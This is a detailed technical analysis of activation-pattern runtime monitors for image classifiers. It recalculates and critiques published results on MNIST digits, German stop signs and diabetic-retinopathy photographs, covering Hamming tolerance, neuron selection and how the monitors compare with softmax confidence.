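For the MNIST monitor this gives $37r + 684$ at γ = 0, $75r + 157$ at γ = 1 and $100r + 41$ at γ = 2, compared with $119r$ for no monitor. The total is lowest at γ = 0 if a missed error counts for more than about 14 false alarms, at γ = 1 if it counts for between about 4.6 and 14, and at γ = 2 if it counts for between about 2.2 and 4.6. Below that, the engineer would do better without the monitor. If an error can injure someone, this calculation will probably favour γ = 0, the setting with the most false alarms, provided that people or other components can cope with the flags.

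### Choosing and reporting on the same images

In the 2018 paper, Cheng and colleagues do not test the chosen γ separately. They use the validation set to choose γ and then report the results "for all validation images". The abstract describes an evaluation on a test set, and the conference version keeps this wording. The confusion may come from MNIST, whose 10,000 extra images are called the test set, but a set is no longer a clean test once it has helped to choose the settings. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues note that training, validation and test sets commonly share no images.

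Choosing the tolerance and measuring its precision on the same images favours a setting that does well on them by chance, so precision on new digits may be a little lower than 31.66%. The effect is probably small, because there were only three settings to choose from and the paper gives the results for all of them. The small number of flags is likely to be a larger source of error.

A cleaner experiment would set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 training images, choose γ on those, and use the test images only once, at the end. The engineers would have to exclude these 10,000 images from both training and the stored sets, or the images' patterns would match the stored ones more often than new images' patterns would.

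Even a clear choice of γ on a benchmark may not be enough outside it. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that, in a physical laboratory, enlarging the stored set with validation data did not solve the problem of false alarms, meaning flags raised under the intended operating conditions. Cheng attributes them to random variation in data collection, such as tiny changes in lighting during the day.

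### No comparison with softmax confidence

Cheng and colleagues mention that the network may assign a high probability to an answer that the monitor flags. They don't say how often this happened, and they don't compare the monitor with softmax confidence. They could easily have done so by flagging the 766, 201 or 60 images with the lowest confidence and counting the errors among them.

The recovered counts allow a rough substitute, which is how often a random misclassified image is farther from the recorded patterns of its predicted class than a random correctly classified image is. Calculated from these counts, the figure is about 82% of pairings, with ties counted as half. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment on MNIST, softmax confidence ranked 97% of pairings correctly. The networks were different, so the exact gap means little, but it is large. Most of the monitor's shortfall comes from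 ties, because 37 misclassified images and 9,197 correctly classified ones all have distance zero.

On ordinary digits, the network's confidence is probably the better error detector. The monitor could still be useful if it caught high-confidence errors or detected unfamiliar inputs. The MNIST experiment tests neither, since it doesn't break down the results by confidence and includes no unfamiliar images.

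### A tiny share of the possible patterns

With γ = 2, the 60,000 training images can add at most 60,000 × 821, or about 49 million, patterns to the stored sets. This is about 0.0045% of the $2^{40}$ possible patterns (calculated here), yet the stored sets contain the patterns of 99.4% of the validation images.

At γ = 0, 92.3% of the validation images exactly repeated a recorded pattern of their predicted class, although the counting argument for a tolerance suggested that exact repeats might be rare. The network evidently produces very few of the possible patterns.

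The 2023 tutorial describes a likely reason. Within one class, some neurons may always be above zero and others always below it, so their bits never change. As an invented example, if 30 of the 40 neurons had fixed bits for the digit 7, only 1,024 patterns would be possible for that digit, and about 6,000 training images could cover many of them. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many different patterns they recorded.

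The monitor would almost certainly flag a random string of 40 bits, but an unfamiliar image that shares features with the digits doesn't produce a random string. The 0.0045% is therefore not evidence that the monitor is strict. Only a test with unfamiliar images can show how often it accepts them.

### What Hamming distance measures

If each bit records whether the network detected a feature, Hamming distance counts the features on which two images differ but ignores how much they differ. A neuron's bit flips if its weighted sum falls from 8 to -8, but not if the sum rises from 0.01 to 8. Slight noise could also flip the bit by lowering the sum from 0.01 to -0.01. If noise pushes three such borderline neurons across zero, the pattern of an image nearly identical to a training image can fall outside a tolerance of 2.

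Hamming distance counts every flipped bit equally, although the neurons don't matter equally to the decision. In the MNIST network, each monitored neuron affects a digit's score through its own weight, so a neuron with a weight near zero barely affects it. If two neurons respond to the same pen stroke, a change in that stroke can flip both bits and be counted twice.

Cheng's 2020 method deals with borderline neurons directly. For each training image, the program calculates lower and upper bounds on every monitored neuron's value under a limited amount of noise. If both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold, it stores a normal bit. If the threshold lies between them, it stores a don't-care bit, which matches either value. The pattern can therefore vary only at neurons that noise could push across the threshold. With five don't-care bits, a recorded pattern stands for 32 patterns, which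 differ from the original in up to five places. A Hamming tolerance of 2 would accept 821 patterns, which differ from the original in any two places at most.

According to the 2023 tutorial, Hamming distance loses its physical interpretation once a neuron has several bits. In the two-bit monitors Cheng describes, for example, 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four rising ranges of values. Moving up one range, from 01 to 10, flips two bits, but moving up two ranges, from 00 to 10, flips only one.

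Wang and colleagues used Hamming distance differently. They replaced the recorded patterns of a class with one central pattern, the one with the smallest total distance to all the others. Because each neuron contributes separately to the distance, each bit of the central pattern takes the value most common among the recorded patterns. Their monitor marks an answer as trusted if its pattern is closer to the centre than any pattern from another class was. It refers answers beyond that to a person, up to the distance that includes 5% of the patterns from other classes, and marks anything farther away as untrusted.

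This monitor needs only ten stored patterns, but it passed 36.73% of the answers on the MNIST test images to a human. It accepted 62.62% as correct and misjudged the remaining 0.65%. The 2018 monitor flagged 7.66% even with no tolerance. The two monitors set their limits differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that many small neighbourhoods describe a digit's patterns better than one large one.

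### When distant images have similar patterns

Hamming distance between patterns can also shrink while the images move apart. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect, called folding, by moving in a straight line from one input to another and recording the pattern at each step. The distance from the starting image grows all the way, but the Hamming distance from the starting pattern may rise and then fall.

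Folding requires at least two hidden layers. A neuron in the first layer switches where a weighted sum of the pixels crosses zero. This boundary is flat, so a straight line can cross it only once, and the neuron never switches back along the line. Neurons in later layers receive values that have already passed through a ReLU, so their boundaries can bend and a straight line can cross them twice.

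A network with a single input $x$ is enough to show this (the numbers are made up). Let the first layer compute $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, x-1)$, and let a neuron in the second layer compute

$$c = \max(0,\; a - 2b - 0.5).$$

At $x = 0$ this neuron is off. At $x = 1$ its output is 0.5, so it is on. At $x = 2$ the sum is 2 - 2 - 0.5, which is negative, so the neuron is off again. A monitor that records only $c$ can't distinguish $x = 2$ from $x = 0$, although it can distinguish $x = 1$ from both.

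To measure folding along a path of patterns, Lewandowski and colleagues compare two numbers. Write $M$ for the greatest Hamming distance from the starting pattern and $T$ for the total number of bit changes along the way. The folding measure is then

$$\chi = 1 - \frac{M}{T}.$$

In the example, the greatest distance is 1 and the bit changes twice, so χ is 1/2. In general, χ is positive if at least one bit changes and then changes back, and zero otherwise.

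*The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Hamming distance from the starting pattern never falls when χ is zero. It also states the converse, but this can fail when two bits change in one step. For example, along the path 00, 01, 10, the distances from the start are 0, 1 and 1, yet χ is 2/3. A positive χ therefore shows that a neuron switched back, but not necessarily that the pattern moved closer to the starting one.

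The same paper shows that folding depends on direction. Calculated from its example, the path 000, 111, 001 has a χ of 0.4, and the reverse path has a χ of 0.6. So χ describes the route between two images, while a monitor compares only the endpoints.

Folding is common in networks trained on MNIST. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues drew lines between test images and found folds on 35% of the paths in networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, and on 97% in networks with two layers of 300. With three layers, the share rose from 44% with 20 neurons per layer to 99% with 200.

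They recorded the neurons of all hidden layers together, whereas the 2018 monitor records one layer. The two-layer results still apply to a monitor of the last hidden layer. First-layer neurons can't switch back, so every fold in those networks must involve a neuron in the second layer, which is the last hidden layer.

These percentages can't be converted into a rate of missed warnings. A path counts as folded if a single neuron switches back, which is more likely with 300 neurons per layer than with 30. The size of the folds hardly changed in the larger networks. The lines also run through blends of two digits, which a camera would rarely capture. Neither paper measures how often an unfamiliar image falls within γ of a recorded pattern.

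Removing the folds might make the network worse. A good digit classifier has to treat a thin 7 and a thick 7 alike even though their pixels differ, and folding may help it do so. Among networks with 60 hidden neurons, Lewandowski and colleagues found that folding increased with depth (correlation 0.987) and that networks that trained poorly folded much less. The correlation comes from the best of five random starting points, so it is weak evidence. *The Space Between* proposes training networks to fold more but does not test the method. If such training improved accuracy, it could also make Hamming distance a poorer guide to how far apart two images are.

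## Stop signs: choosing which neurons to monitor

The MNIST monitor could cover a whole layer because that layer had only 40 neurons. For layers that exceed the practical BDD limit of around 200 bits, Cheng and colleagues propose recording only the neurons that matter most to the decision. The other neurons can then take any value without causing a flag.

Cheng and colleagues monitored only some of the neurons in the second experiment of their 2018 paper, on a network that recognises German traffic signs. The monitor covered the stop sign class and 21 of the 84 neurons in the last layer before the outputs. All 84 would have stayed well below the limit, so they didn't have to drop any. But dropping neurons also makes a monitor accept more activation patterns, and they treat the number of monitored neurons, like γ, as a way to control this.

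### The gradient rule

The selection rule measures how strongly the score of a class reacts to each neuron. Write $n_i$ for the output of neuron $i$ and $n_c$ for the score of class $c$. The engineer computes the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron and keeps the neuron if

$$\left|\frac{\partial n_c}{\partial n_i}\right|$$

is large. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a classification, use the same kind of derivative. The rule takes the absolute value because a neuron that lowers the stop-sign score is as informative as one that raises it.

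In the last layer before the outputs, the derivative is very simple. If the output layer has no activation function of its own, the score is a weighted sum,

$$n_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ci}\, n_i,$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. Raising $n_i$ by 1 changes the score by $w_{ci}$, so the derivative is just the weight that connects the neuron to the class. In earlier layers, the derivative can vary from image to image because the ReLU neurons in between switch on and off. The engineer would then need some way to combine the values from many images, and the 2018 paper doesn't specify one.

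A made-up layer with four neurons shows how the rule works and where it can fail. The last two columns give the most each neuron can change the stop-sign score and the gap between the stop-sign and yield-sign scores.

| Neuron | Weight to "stop" | Weight to "yield" | Highest output | Effect on "stop" score | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | -0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| B | -0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
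| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | -0.1 | 20 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If an engineer follows the rule of keeping the three neurons with the largest weights, the stop-sign monitor will cover A, B and C. But C adds the same amount to the stop-sign and yield-sign scores, so it can't affect the choice between them. D can affect that choice more than any other neuron, but the rule drops it because its weight is small and the rule ignores the size of its output.

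D's low rank is also partly due to the arbitrary scale of its weights. Suppose the engineer divides all of D's incoming weights and its constant by 20 and multiplies its outgoing weights by 20. A ReLU neuron's output shrinks in proportion to its input, so the two changes cancel. The network gives the same scores as before, and D is on for the same images. But D's weight to "stop" is now 2.0, which moves it from last place to first. Two networks with identical outputs and activation patterns can therefore get different monitors.

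Multiplying each weight by the neuron's output removes this dependence on scale. *NERO* (2025), a method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, does something similar. For each output $c$, it starts from neuron $j$'s share of the total input,

$$\frac{a_j w_{jc}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kc}},$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's output, and uses these shares to calculate the neuron's relevance. *NERO* uses relevance to score new inputs and not to pick neurons for a BDD. An engineer could still average such contributions over the training images of a class and keep the neurons with the largest averages.

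### Dropping neurons can only remove flags

At a fixed γ, a monitor on a subset of neurons never flags an input that the monitor on the full layer accepts. Let $S$ be the set of monitored neurons. The Hamming distance between patterns $p$ and $q$ on those neurons is

$$H_S(p,q) = \sum_{i \in S} |p_i - q_i| \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} |p_i - q_i| = H(p,q),$$

because leaving out a position removes either a 0 or a 1 from the sum. If a new pattern is within γ of some recorded pattern on the full layer, it is also within γ of that pattern on the subset.

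The recorded pattern 11010 and the new pattern 01001 differ in the first, fourth and fifth bits, so their distance is 3, and a monitor with γ = 1 flags the new input. If the engineer monitors only the first three neurons, the patterns become 110 and 010. Their distance is then 1, so the monitor no longer flags the input.

Like raising γ, dropping neurons therefore can't increase the share of errors caught, but it can raise or lower precision. Raising γ by one permits one more mismatch on any monitored neuron, whereas dropping 63 of 84 neurons permits any number of mismatches, provided they all fall on those 63. Even at γ = 0, each recorded 21-bit pattern then matches $2^{63}$ patterns of the full layer, or about 9 quintillion.

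The guarantee applies only if γ stays the same. In the example, the three-neuron monitor with γ = 0 flags the new input, whereas the five-neuron monitor with γ = 3 accepts it. An engineer who drops neurons can lower γ to recover some of the lost strictness, and so has to choose the subset and γ together. Monitoring a subset is easy to program, and Cheng later called it a straightforward extension of the basic method, but choosing the subset is harder.

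### The stop-sign results

The images come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), described in *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012). Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of daytime video while driving in Germany and cut out 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes. As the car approached a sign, the camera filmed it many times, from far away to close up. They call this sequence a track and kept 30 images from each one, because signs that drivers pass slowly, such as stop signs, would otherwise have filled the collection with near-duplicates. Each physical sign appears in only one track.

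Cheng and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers, fully connected layers of 240 and 84 neurons, and 43 outputs. It classified 99.98% of the training images and 96.73% of the validation images correctly. They built the stop-sign monitor from a quarter of the neurons in the 84-neuron layer and raised γ from 0 to 3. The percentages in the table come from the paper, and the counts are calculated. As before, a false alarm is a flag on a correctly classified image.

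| γ | Images flagged | Flag precision | Flags | Errors among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The counts assume 240 images, the smallest number that fits all eight percentages. It fits only if the paper truncated the last two precision figures to two decimals instead of rounding them. 480 images, with every count doubled, would also fit, but 240 is more plausible for one class out of 43.

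Cheng and colleagues consider γ = 0 too strict here, since the monitor flagged about a third of the images while the network's overall misclassification rate was only 3.27%. Raising γ to 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and missed only two of the eight errors caught at γ = 0. This trade-off is much better than on MNIST, where the larger tolerance also removed most of the caught errors. The total number of errors among the 240 images is unknown, but there were at least eight and the monitor caught six at γ = 3, so it caught at most 75% of them.

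Subtracting neighbouring rows shows how far the errors were from the recorded patterns. The network misclassified one of the 43 images at distance 1, none of the 19 at distance 2, one of the six at distance 3, and six of the 11 farther away. Nearly all the monitor's success therefore comes from those last 11 images.

A standard 95% interval for 6 out of 11 is about 28% to 79%. Even the lower end is more than eight times the network's average error rate, so the result suggests that distant patterns are a warning sign. It can't establish that a flag is more likely to be right than wrong, because one fewer error among the 11 flags would have lowered the precision to 45%. It also can't show that γ = 3 is better than γ = 2, because the two settings differ by only six flags, one on an error and five on correct answers.

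The interval also assumes that the images are independent, which they probably aren't. At 30 images per track, 240 images would be exactly eight physical signs. All six flagged errors could be photographs of one sign that was dirty or half hidden by a branch.

### Which errors did the monitor catch?

The paper does not specify whether the evaluated images were real stop signs or images that the network classified as stop signs. In operation, a stop-sign monitor is used only when the network classifies an image as a stop sign, so the only errors it can catch are other signs mistaken for stop signs.

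The count of 240, however, suggests that the images were selected by true label. That would give a multiple of 30 if the validation set consists of whole tracks, as the official one does. Selection by the network's answer would give a multiple of 30 only by chance, because misclassifications would add or remove images one at a time. The errors in the table may therefore be real stop signs that the network misclassified.

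Missing a stop sign is the more dangerous mistake, but this monitor would not detect it on the road. If the network mistook a stop sign for a speed limit, the monitor would check the stored set for that speed limit, which the experiment didn't include. The precision of 54.54% would then describe a lookup that never happens in operation. Settling this would require the evaluation code or a new run. A natural place to start is the notebook for monitoring on GTSRB that Cheng and colleagues published with their toolkit.

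The network's accuracy also affects the monitor's precision. A more accurate network makes fewer errors for the monitor to find, so precision will be lower unless false alarms fall too. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports that the best entry in the first round of the GTSRB competition classified 98.98% of the test images correctly. If the two sets of images were equally hard, that entry made less than a third as many errors as the network in the monitoring experiment.

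### How much 21 neurons can distinguish

Twenty-one bits allow $2^{21}$ = 2,097,152 patterns. The number of patterns within distance 3 of a recorded one is

$$1 + 21 + 210 + 1{,}330 = 1{,}562.$$

Multiplying this by the number of training images gives an upper bound on the size of the stored set. The full GTSRB training set has about 780 stop-sign images; Stallkamp and colleagues show the class sizes only in a chart. The official validation set is a third of the full training set. If Cheng and colleagues held out 240 stop-sign images from the full training set, they had about 540 left for the monitor. The table gives the bound for both 780 and 540 images, and all its figures are calculations.

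| γ | Patterns around one recorded pattern | Largest possible accepted share, 780 images | Largest possible accepted share, 540 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 22 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 232 | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 1,562 | 58% | 40% |

The true shares are smaller because the neighbourhoods overlap. Two recorded patterns that differ in one bit share 422 of their 1,562 neighbours at γ = 3. Many training images probably also have the same pattern, since about two thirds of the validation images exactly matched a recorded pattern.

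Even so, the bound shows that a monitor on only a few neurons can accept a large share of the possible patterns. The stop-sign monitor at γ = 3 might accept a substantial share of the patterns that 21 neurons can produce, whereas the same calculation gave at most 0.0045% for the 40-neuron MNIST monitor at γ = 2. An unfamiliar image would then have a fair chance of passing even if its bits had nothing to do with stop signs. With all 84 neurons and the same γ, the bound would be far below a trillionth of a percent. The 2018 paper doesn't report results for all 84, so the benefit of the selection remains unknown.

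A monitor this small doesn't need a BDD. A plain table with one bit for each of the 2,097,152 patterns takes 256 kilobytes and can be checked in a single step. At 84 neurons such a table is impossible, and a BDD becomes useful. The gradient rule was meant to keep layers small enough for BDDs, but here it left so few neurons that simpler storage would do.

### Neurons that stay on or off within a class

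An engineer can also choose neurons that behave consistently, rather than those that influence the score. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a rule of this kind from *Test Case Prioritization with Neuron Valuation Based Pattern* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The rule selects neurons whose values before the ReLU are always above zero, or always below it, for the images of a class. The monitor stores a bound for each selected neuron. During operation, it counts how many neurons violate their bounds and reports the input as abnormal if the count exceeds a threshold.

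Neurons whose bit is the same in every recorded pattern are preferable because a new input with the other value is one step farther from all of those patterns. When a bit varies, another recorded pattern may match the new value, in which case the change adds no distance. A neuron that is on for half of the stop signs and off for the other half may therefore contribute little, even if its weight is large.

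The selected neurons, stored as bits, have only one pattern per class, so the number of violations is the Hamming distance from that pattern. The monitor becomes much smaller but can no longer recognise unusual combinations. Suppose that in every stop-sign image, exactly one of two neurons is on. A BDD that records both can flag an image in which both are on. Yan and colleagues' rule would discard both neurons because each is sometimes on and sometimes off.

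A strict "always" is also fragile, since one odd training image is enough to disqualify a neuron. Activation frequency allows a softer rule, such as keeping neurons that are on in at least 99% or at most 1% of a class's images. *Neuron Activation Frequency Based Test Case Prioritization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses activation frequency to decide which test inputs to run first. Comparing classes also helps. A neuron that stays in the same state across all classes, as happens in the medical network of the next section, can't help distinguish them, although an unfamiliar input might still switch it.

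### Keeping only what a proof requires

Neither the gradient rule nor the consistency rule determines how many neurons to keep, and the 2018 paper gives no reason for choosing 25%. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a criterion that sets this number. It describes a class by a pattern that assigns each hidden neuron 0, 1 or \* (a don't-care bit). A verification program then tries to prove that the network assigns every input with this pattern to that class.

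Geng and colleagues' basic algorithm starts with the most detailed pattern and tries replacing one neuron's state at a time with \*. It keeps the \* if the proof still succeeds and restores the neuron's state otherwise. In the final pattern, replacing any remaining state with \* would make the proof fail. Because each attempt requires running the verification program, which takes a lot of computation, they also developed a version that samples neurons and another that estimates the essential ones from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the network's answer.

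Geng and colleagues illustrate the gain with a network for avoiding collisions between drones, which recommends one of five manoeuvres. For the recommendation "weak left" in one type of encounter, the detailed pattern covered 26.36% of the relevant inputs, and the pattern with fewer neurons covered 32.43%. By the subset argument, dropping neurons can only enlarge the accepted region, which is the aim here as long as the proof holds. For VGG-19, a much larger image network, the proofs are still impractical, so they could only estimate which neurons are essential.

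The proof is of limited use to a monitor. It establishes that the network answers "stop" for every input with the pattern, but during operation the network's answer is already known. It does not establish that the object really is a stop sign, because the verification program has no information about the road. The proof does rule out that a small disturbance changes the answer while the pattern stays the same, which is useful against unstable decisions but not against decisions that are stable and wrong.

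### Neurons with little influence may still carry a warning

The gradient rule is based on the assumption that the neurons with the most influence on the score are also the best ones to monitor. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found evidence against this for very unfamiliar inputs. They applied singular value decomposition to the output layer's weight matrix to find the directions in which changing the neuron outputs affects the scores most and least. They then used these directions to split each input's activations into a decisive part and an insignificant part.

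When the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, the insignificant part separated them from familiar images better than the full activations did. Zöngür and colleagues explain that training for classification leaves this part largely unchanged, so the part retains information that the classifier doesn't need. When the unfamiliar images were closer to the training data, the decisive part was more useful, and some existing detection methods improved when they used only that part.

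These results don't carry over directly to an activation-pattern monitor, because the directions combine many neurons and the method uses exact values instead of bits. They still suggest that the choice of neurons should depend on the monitor's purpose. Neurons with large weights are a reasonable choice for catching a yield sign that the network mistakes for a stop sign. The 63 neurons left out of the stop-sign monitor might have been more informative for detecting images that don't show a traffic sign.

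## Retinal images: exact matching without tolerance

The monitor for retinal photographs flagged fewer than 1% of images, even though it was stricter than the stop-sign monitor. It covered all 512 neurons of its layer and accepted only exact matches to stored patterns, whereas the stop-sign monitor covered only a quarter of its layer and, at its loosest setting, allowed three mismatches.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its signs include abnormal, leaky blood vessels and pale fatty deposits. Ubotica Technologies, an Irish company, built a network that classifies photographs of the back of the eye as DR (signs of the disease) or NonDR (no signs). Ubotica and fortiss examined this network in 2019 and 2020. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

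The developers started from InceptionV3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They added two fully connected layers of 1,024 and 512 neurons and trained the whole network on a public collection of retinal images, 9,316 with signs of the disease and 25,810 without. They monitored the 512-neuron layer, the last one before the two outputs, because they assumed it held the most high-level features.

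Sahu and colleagues mention a pattern database but don't say whether it was stored as a BDD. According to Cheng and colleagues, the software used in the study records patterns in BDDs, but a layer of 512 neurons is well above the practical limit for BDDs. Sahu and colleagues also don't say whether they excluded the patterns of misclassified training images, which the 2018 method leaves out.

### Nine errors out of 784

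An appendix to the paper sorts 3,483 images by their true class, their predicted class and the class under which the database stored the same pattern. The table below regroups those counts. All its figures are calculated from the appendix, and the confidences are averages weighted by the number of images.

| Stored sets that contain the pattern | Images | Errors | Error rate | Average confidence |
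|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 3,334 | 720 | 21.6% | 0.91 |
| Both classes | 122 | 55 | 45.1% | 0.52 |
| Other class only | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Neither class | 27 | 9 | 33.3% | 0.96 |
| All images | 3,483 | 784 | 22.5% | 0.89 |

The paper doesn't specify where the 3,483 images came from. They make up about a tenth of the collection and contain nearly the same share of diseased eyes as the whole, so the developers probably held them back from training.

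The classifier was weak: it was right on 77.5% of the images, while labeling every eye healthy would have been right on 73.7%. Only 27 images had an unseen pattern, and nine of those were errors, so the monitor caught about 1% of the classifier's 784 errors. Flag precision was 33%, but with so few flags the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 52%. That range includes the network's average error rate of 22.5%, so these data can't establish that flagged images were more likely to be misclassified than unflagged ones.

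For a screening tool, the worst error is calling a diseased eye healthy. The network made this error on 341 of the 915 diseased eyes, and the monitor flagged two of those 341.

The network's confidence on the 27 unseen patterns averaged between 0.92 and 0.98 in each of the four combinations of true and predicted class. Sahu and colleagues conclude that a confidence score can't identify unknown cases. The results partly support this. If the confidence were a fair probability, the 27 images would have contained about one error instead of nine, and a doctor who double-checked only low-confidence answers would have missed most of them. But the network was right on the other 18, and the paper doesn't say whether anyone looked at the photographs to see if they were unusual.

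Unseen patterns also occurred more often in images that the network classified as DR (1.9%) than in those it classified as NonDR (0.3%) (calculations). One possible reason is that the training data contained far fewer diseased eyes, so the database had fewer patterns for them.

A Hamming tolerance can only remove flags, so nine errors is the most this monitor could catch on these images with the recorded patterns. To catch more, the engineers would have had to record more about each image, for instance by adding neurons from another layer or splitting each neuron's values into more than two ranges.

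### Patterns stored under both classes

A pattern that training images of both classes have produced is a different kind of warning. The network misclassified 55 of the 122 images with such patterns (second row of the table). This 45% error rate is twice the average and close to chance.

A made-up layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. The first neuron counts towards DR and the second counts equally towards NonDR. Outputs of 2 and 1 give DR, and outputs of 1 and 2 give NonDR, but the pattern is 11 both times. The bits leave out how strongly each neuron responded, which determines the class in this example. In the retinal network, too, the boundary between the classes can run through the region that one pattern covers. Images close to that boundary get almost equal scores for both classes, which explains why the average confidence on the 122 images was barely above 0.5, the lowest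 value possible with two classes.

The monitor Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 would flag none of these images, because it checks only the patterns stored for the predicted class, and each image's pattern is among them.

Catching these cases takes a second lookup. With two classes, the engineer can compute the overlap in advance,

$$B = Z_{\text{DR}} \cap Z_{\text{NonDR}},$$

which on BDDs is a single "and" operation, and have the monitor report any pattern in $B$ as ambiguous. A monitor that flagged both unseen and ambiguous patterns would have flagged 149 of the 3,483 images, 64 of them errors. Precision would have been 43% and the share of errors caught 8% (calculations). Both figures are better than with unseen patterns alone, although 720 errors would still have gone through.

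However, the network's confidence already contains most of this second signal. The averages are so close to the minimum that, by calculation, at least three quarters of the 122 images must have had a confidence below 0.6. A simple threshold would have found those images without any stored patterns. Entropy, which *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes as another measure of uncertainty, would add nothing, because with two classes it ranks images exactly as confidence does. The published table gives only averages, so it doesn't show how many other images the threshold would have flagged.

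An engineer could also try to prevent the overlap. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, examined this on MNIST with one pattern per digit. Each pattern fixes a neuron's state if at least a share δ of the digit's training images agree on it, and leaves the neuron free otherwise. With δ = 1, they could construct an input that fitted the patterns of any two digits. With δ = 0.99, they proved that no such input exists for any pair. Lowering δ fixes more neurons, and no input can fit two patterns if a neuron must be on in one and off in the other.

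With the stricter patterns, however, the share of test images that fitted the pattern of their own digit fell from 97.5% to 78.2% (calculated from the reported counts), so a monitor built on them would have flagged more than a fifth of ordinary digits. A Hamming tolerance of γ bits loosens the match instead, but it creates overlap whenever two patterns from different classes differ in at most 2γ bits, because at least one pattern then lies within γ bits of both.

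### Why almost every pattern had occurred before

Of the 3,483 images, 99.2% exactly repeated a recorded pattern, compared with 92.3% on the digits, where there were only 40 neurons. The higher rate needs explaining because a layer of 512 neurons has $2^{512}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{154}$.

The likely explanation is that many neurons never changed state within a class, as with the digits. Sahu and colleagues don't say this, but their coverage figures imply it. They used a metric that Cheng and colleagues defined in 2018, which counts how many on and off states a set of images produces. Each of the 512 neurons can be on or off, so there are 1,024 possible states. In the final network, after 110 rounds of training, the DR images produced 600 of them and the NonDR images 610.

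Every neuron is either on or off for any given image, so each contributes at least one state. If $u$ neurons appear in both states, the total is

$$2u + (512 - u) = 512 + u.$$

This gives $u$ = 88 for DR and $u$ = 98 for NonDR. Only about a sixth to a fifth of the neurons ever changed state within a class.

The inference assumes that the developers counted states as Cheng and colleagues define them. The developers also counted the on/off combinations of every pair of neurons, which allows a check. If exactly 88 neurons change, the DR images must, by calculation, produce between 171,956 and 179,612 of these combinations, and the paper gives 176,847. The NonDR count also falls within its expected range. Applying the result to the monitor also assumes that the developers measured coverage on the images whose patterns they stored, which the paper doesn't confirm.

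If so, at least 512 - 88 - 98 = 326 neurons were constant in both classes. Each must have had the same value for DR as for NonDR, because 122 images matched patterns in both stored sets, and the sets could not share a pattern if any neuron were always on for one class and always off for the other. So at least 326 of the 512 bits, almost two thirds, were the same for every recorded image.

Constant neurons are only part of the explanation, since 88 changing neurons still allow about $3 \times 10^{26}$ patterns. But the metric counts a neuron as changing even if only one image out of thousands switches it. Many of the 88 may have switched rarely, and others may have switched together. The number of different patterns in the database would show how varied the patterns were, but the paper doesn't give it.

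A constant neuron is either "dead", meaning off for every image in the sample, or always on, and the coverage figures don't distinguish between the two. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) lists poor starting weights, too high a learning rate and data that never reach the neuron's active region as possible causes of dead neurons. A neuron that is dead on all inputs outputs only zeros, so removing it shrinks the network without changing any answer. An always-on neuron has a constant bit, but its output varies and the decision may depend on it.

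The number of neurons in the layer that changed state on DR images, calculated the same way, varied during training. It was 113 after the first round, 344 after 20 rounds, 223 after 60 and 88 at the end. Sahu and colleagues attribute the rise to learning features of the retina and the fall to unlearning features from ImageNet.

They took the low final coverage as a sign that the network could be smaller, and removed 74% of it. Overall accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 76.9%, and predictions took less than half the time, a useful gain for a network meant to run on a chip inside the camera. But accuracy shifted between the classes. On diseased eyes it dropped from 63.0% to 59.1%, which would work out to about 36 more missed cases among 915 diseased eyes.

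Bits that never change made the network easy to shrink but hard to monitor, because they carry little information. The accuracies in the monitoring results match those of the full-size network, so the paper does not show how the monitor would perform on the smaller one. Other networks may suit a monitor better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Geng and colleagues found no pattern at δ = 1 that all training images of a class shared.

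### Similar cases for doctors

The developers found they could also use the patterns to retrieve training images. If the database links each pattern to the images that produced it, a program can look up a new patient's pattern and show the doctor those images. A BDD alone can't do this, because it represents only which patterns are in the set, not which images produced them. Ubotica built this function into its application.

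Sahu and colleagues present the retrieved images as evidence that a doctor can study before accepting or rejecting the network's decision. In the press release *Medical technology* (2021), the institute fortiss describes this as an additional independent review. Holger Pfeifer of fortiss explains in the interview *Deep learning: how artificial neural networks can support diagnostics* that experts had already classified the retrieved images, so the doctor sees that the network decided similarly on similar cases.

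The paper's main argument for trusting the patterns is the row of zeros in the table, which shows that no image had a pattern stored only under the class the network did not choose. Sahu and colleagues infer that the network effectively assigned classes according to the patterns it had learned in training. This is a fair description of the network but a weak reason for trust, because the same agreement holds for the errors. In 720 of the 784 errors (92%), the pattern was stored only under the wrong class that the network had chosen.

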